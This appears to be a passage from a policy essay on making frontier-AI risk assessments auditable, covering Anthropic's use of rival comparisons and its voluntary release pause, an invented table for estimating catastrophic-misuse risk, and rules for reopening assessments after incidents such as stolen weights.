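The policy limits how Anthropic may use comparisons with its rivals. The company must acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models. This is a good rule, and in the invented example it would stop a developer from reporting only the 2. If a comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must both approve the report. But both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance, and the policy requires a full outside review only in limited circumstances.

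On 30 November, Anthropic voluntarily paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed its next training run from November to January, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports. The delay could continue if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that the industry has to slow down.

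The delay is evidence that a leading company can slow down on its own, at least for six weeks, even just days after its shares began trading. It does not replace the old commitment, because Anthropic chose the timing and length itself, and an assessor can count only measures that a developer has bound itself to take.

### Why "shall fully consider" cannot be audited

An auditor cannot check compliance with the draft standard's words "shall fully consider", because they do not require a company to run a test, record a number or stay below a limit. A developer that discussed biological weapons for ten minutes and one that ran an eight-week trial could both claim to have fully considered them, and no evidence could prove either wrong. ISO's own drafting rules define a requirement as having objectively verifiable criteria, which this phrase lacks.

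Gomez and colleagues found a similar problem in the EU's AI Act, whose definition of a serious incident includes infringing legal obligations that protect fundamental rights. Before a developer can apply this part of the definition, someone has to list the obligations, decide what infringes each one, and find signs of infringement in data the developer holds.

A version of clause 5.3 that an auditor could check might read: "The provider shall estimate the additional deaths per year from each scenario above its stated severity threshold, give the range, and release the system only if the average is below its published limit." The auditor could ask for the estimate, repeat the calculation and find that the provider had not met the requirement. Environmental and societal harm would need similar sentences with their own measures.

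The table sets out what the blank clauses 7.3.1 (consequence) and 7.3.2 (likelihood) could contain, with a final line for the decision.

| Line | Invented example | Evidence needed | Reopen the assessment if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3.1 Severity threshold | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | The law or framework, with its date | The definition changes |
| 7.3.1 Scenario | One kind of attack | Scope decisions, with reasons | New tools or knowledge open another route |
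| 7.3.1 Deaths per success | 1,000, and a worst plausible case | Past events; studies of how the weapon behaves | An event falls outside the range |
| 7.3.1 Other harm | Below the thresholds for environment and society | Expert estimates of spread and recovery time | Damage proves lasting |
| 7.3.2 Baseline without AI | 2 attempts a year; 1% succeed | Records of past plots | Attempts become more common |
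| 7.3.2 With the unprotected model | 3 attempts a year; 2% succeed | Uplift studies and question tests | The model gains abilities, or a better study finds more uplift |
| 7.3.2 Attackers denied help | 90% | Timed attempts to get past the safeguards; ban tests | Someone finds a general way past them or steals the weights |
| 7.3.2 Help from rivals | Half of those refused | Tests of rival models; an estimate of how many people switch | A rival adds or drops safeguards |
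| 7.3.2 Remaining risk | 4 deaths a year (0.6 to 27), average 8; 22 including the rival | The full calculation | Any input leaves its range |
| Decision | Accepted, refused or accepted with conditions; limit, name and expiry date | The safety case and an independent review | The expiry date passes |

### Reopening the assessment

Some of these events should reopen the assessment before anyone comes to harm. Gomez and colleagues point out that under SB 53 a theft of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death, injury or property damage. Developers will probably never see that harm, because it happens outside their systems. The public health rule for smallpox is better, because countries must report even a single case to the World Health Organization. Gomez and colleagues propose that stolen weights, help with a CBRN weapon and a developer's loss of control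 over its model also be reported without waiting for harm.

Near misses should count as well. If a user obtained a dangerous answer and then gave up for lack of money, nobody was hurt, but the safeguards still failed, so the assessor should lower the 90%.

Scheduled reviews catch slower changes. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year and updates its report on a model after a major incident, or when a closed model becomes downloadable. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, which suits uplift estimates better than a yearly review.

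Reopening an assessment achieves little without a deadline and a rule for what happens in the meantime. For example, the developer could have one month to bring the estimate back below the limit, and have to restrict access if it fails to do so. A developer can't restrict access to a model that people have already downloaded, so the assessor should base the decision to release a downloadable model on the upper end of the estimated range.
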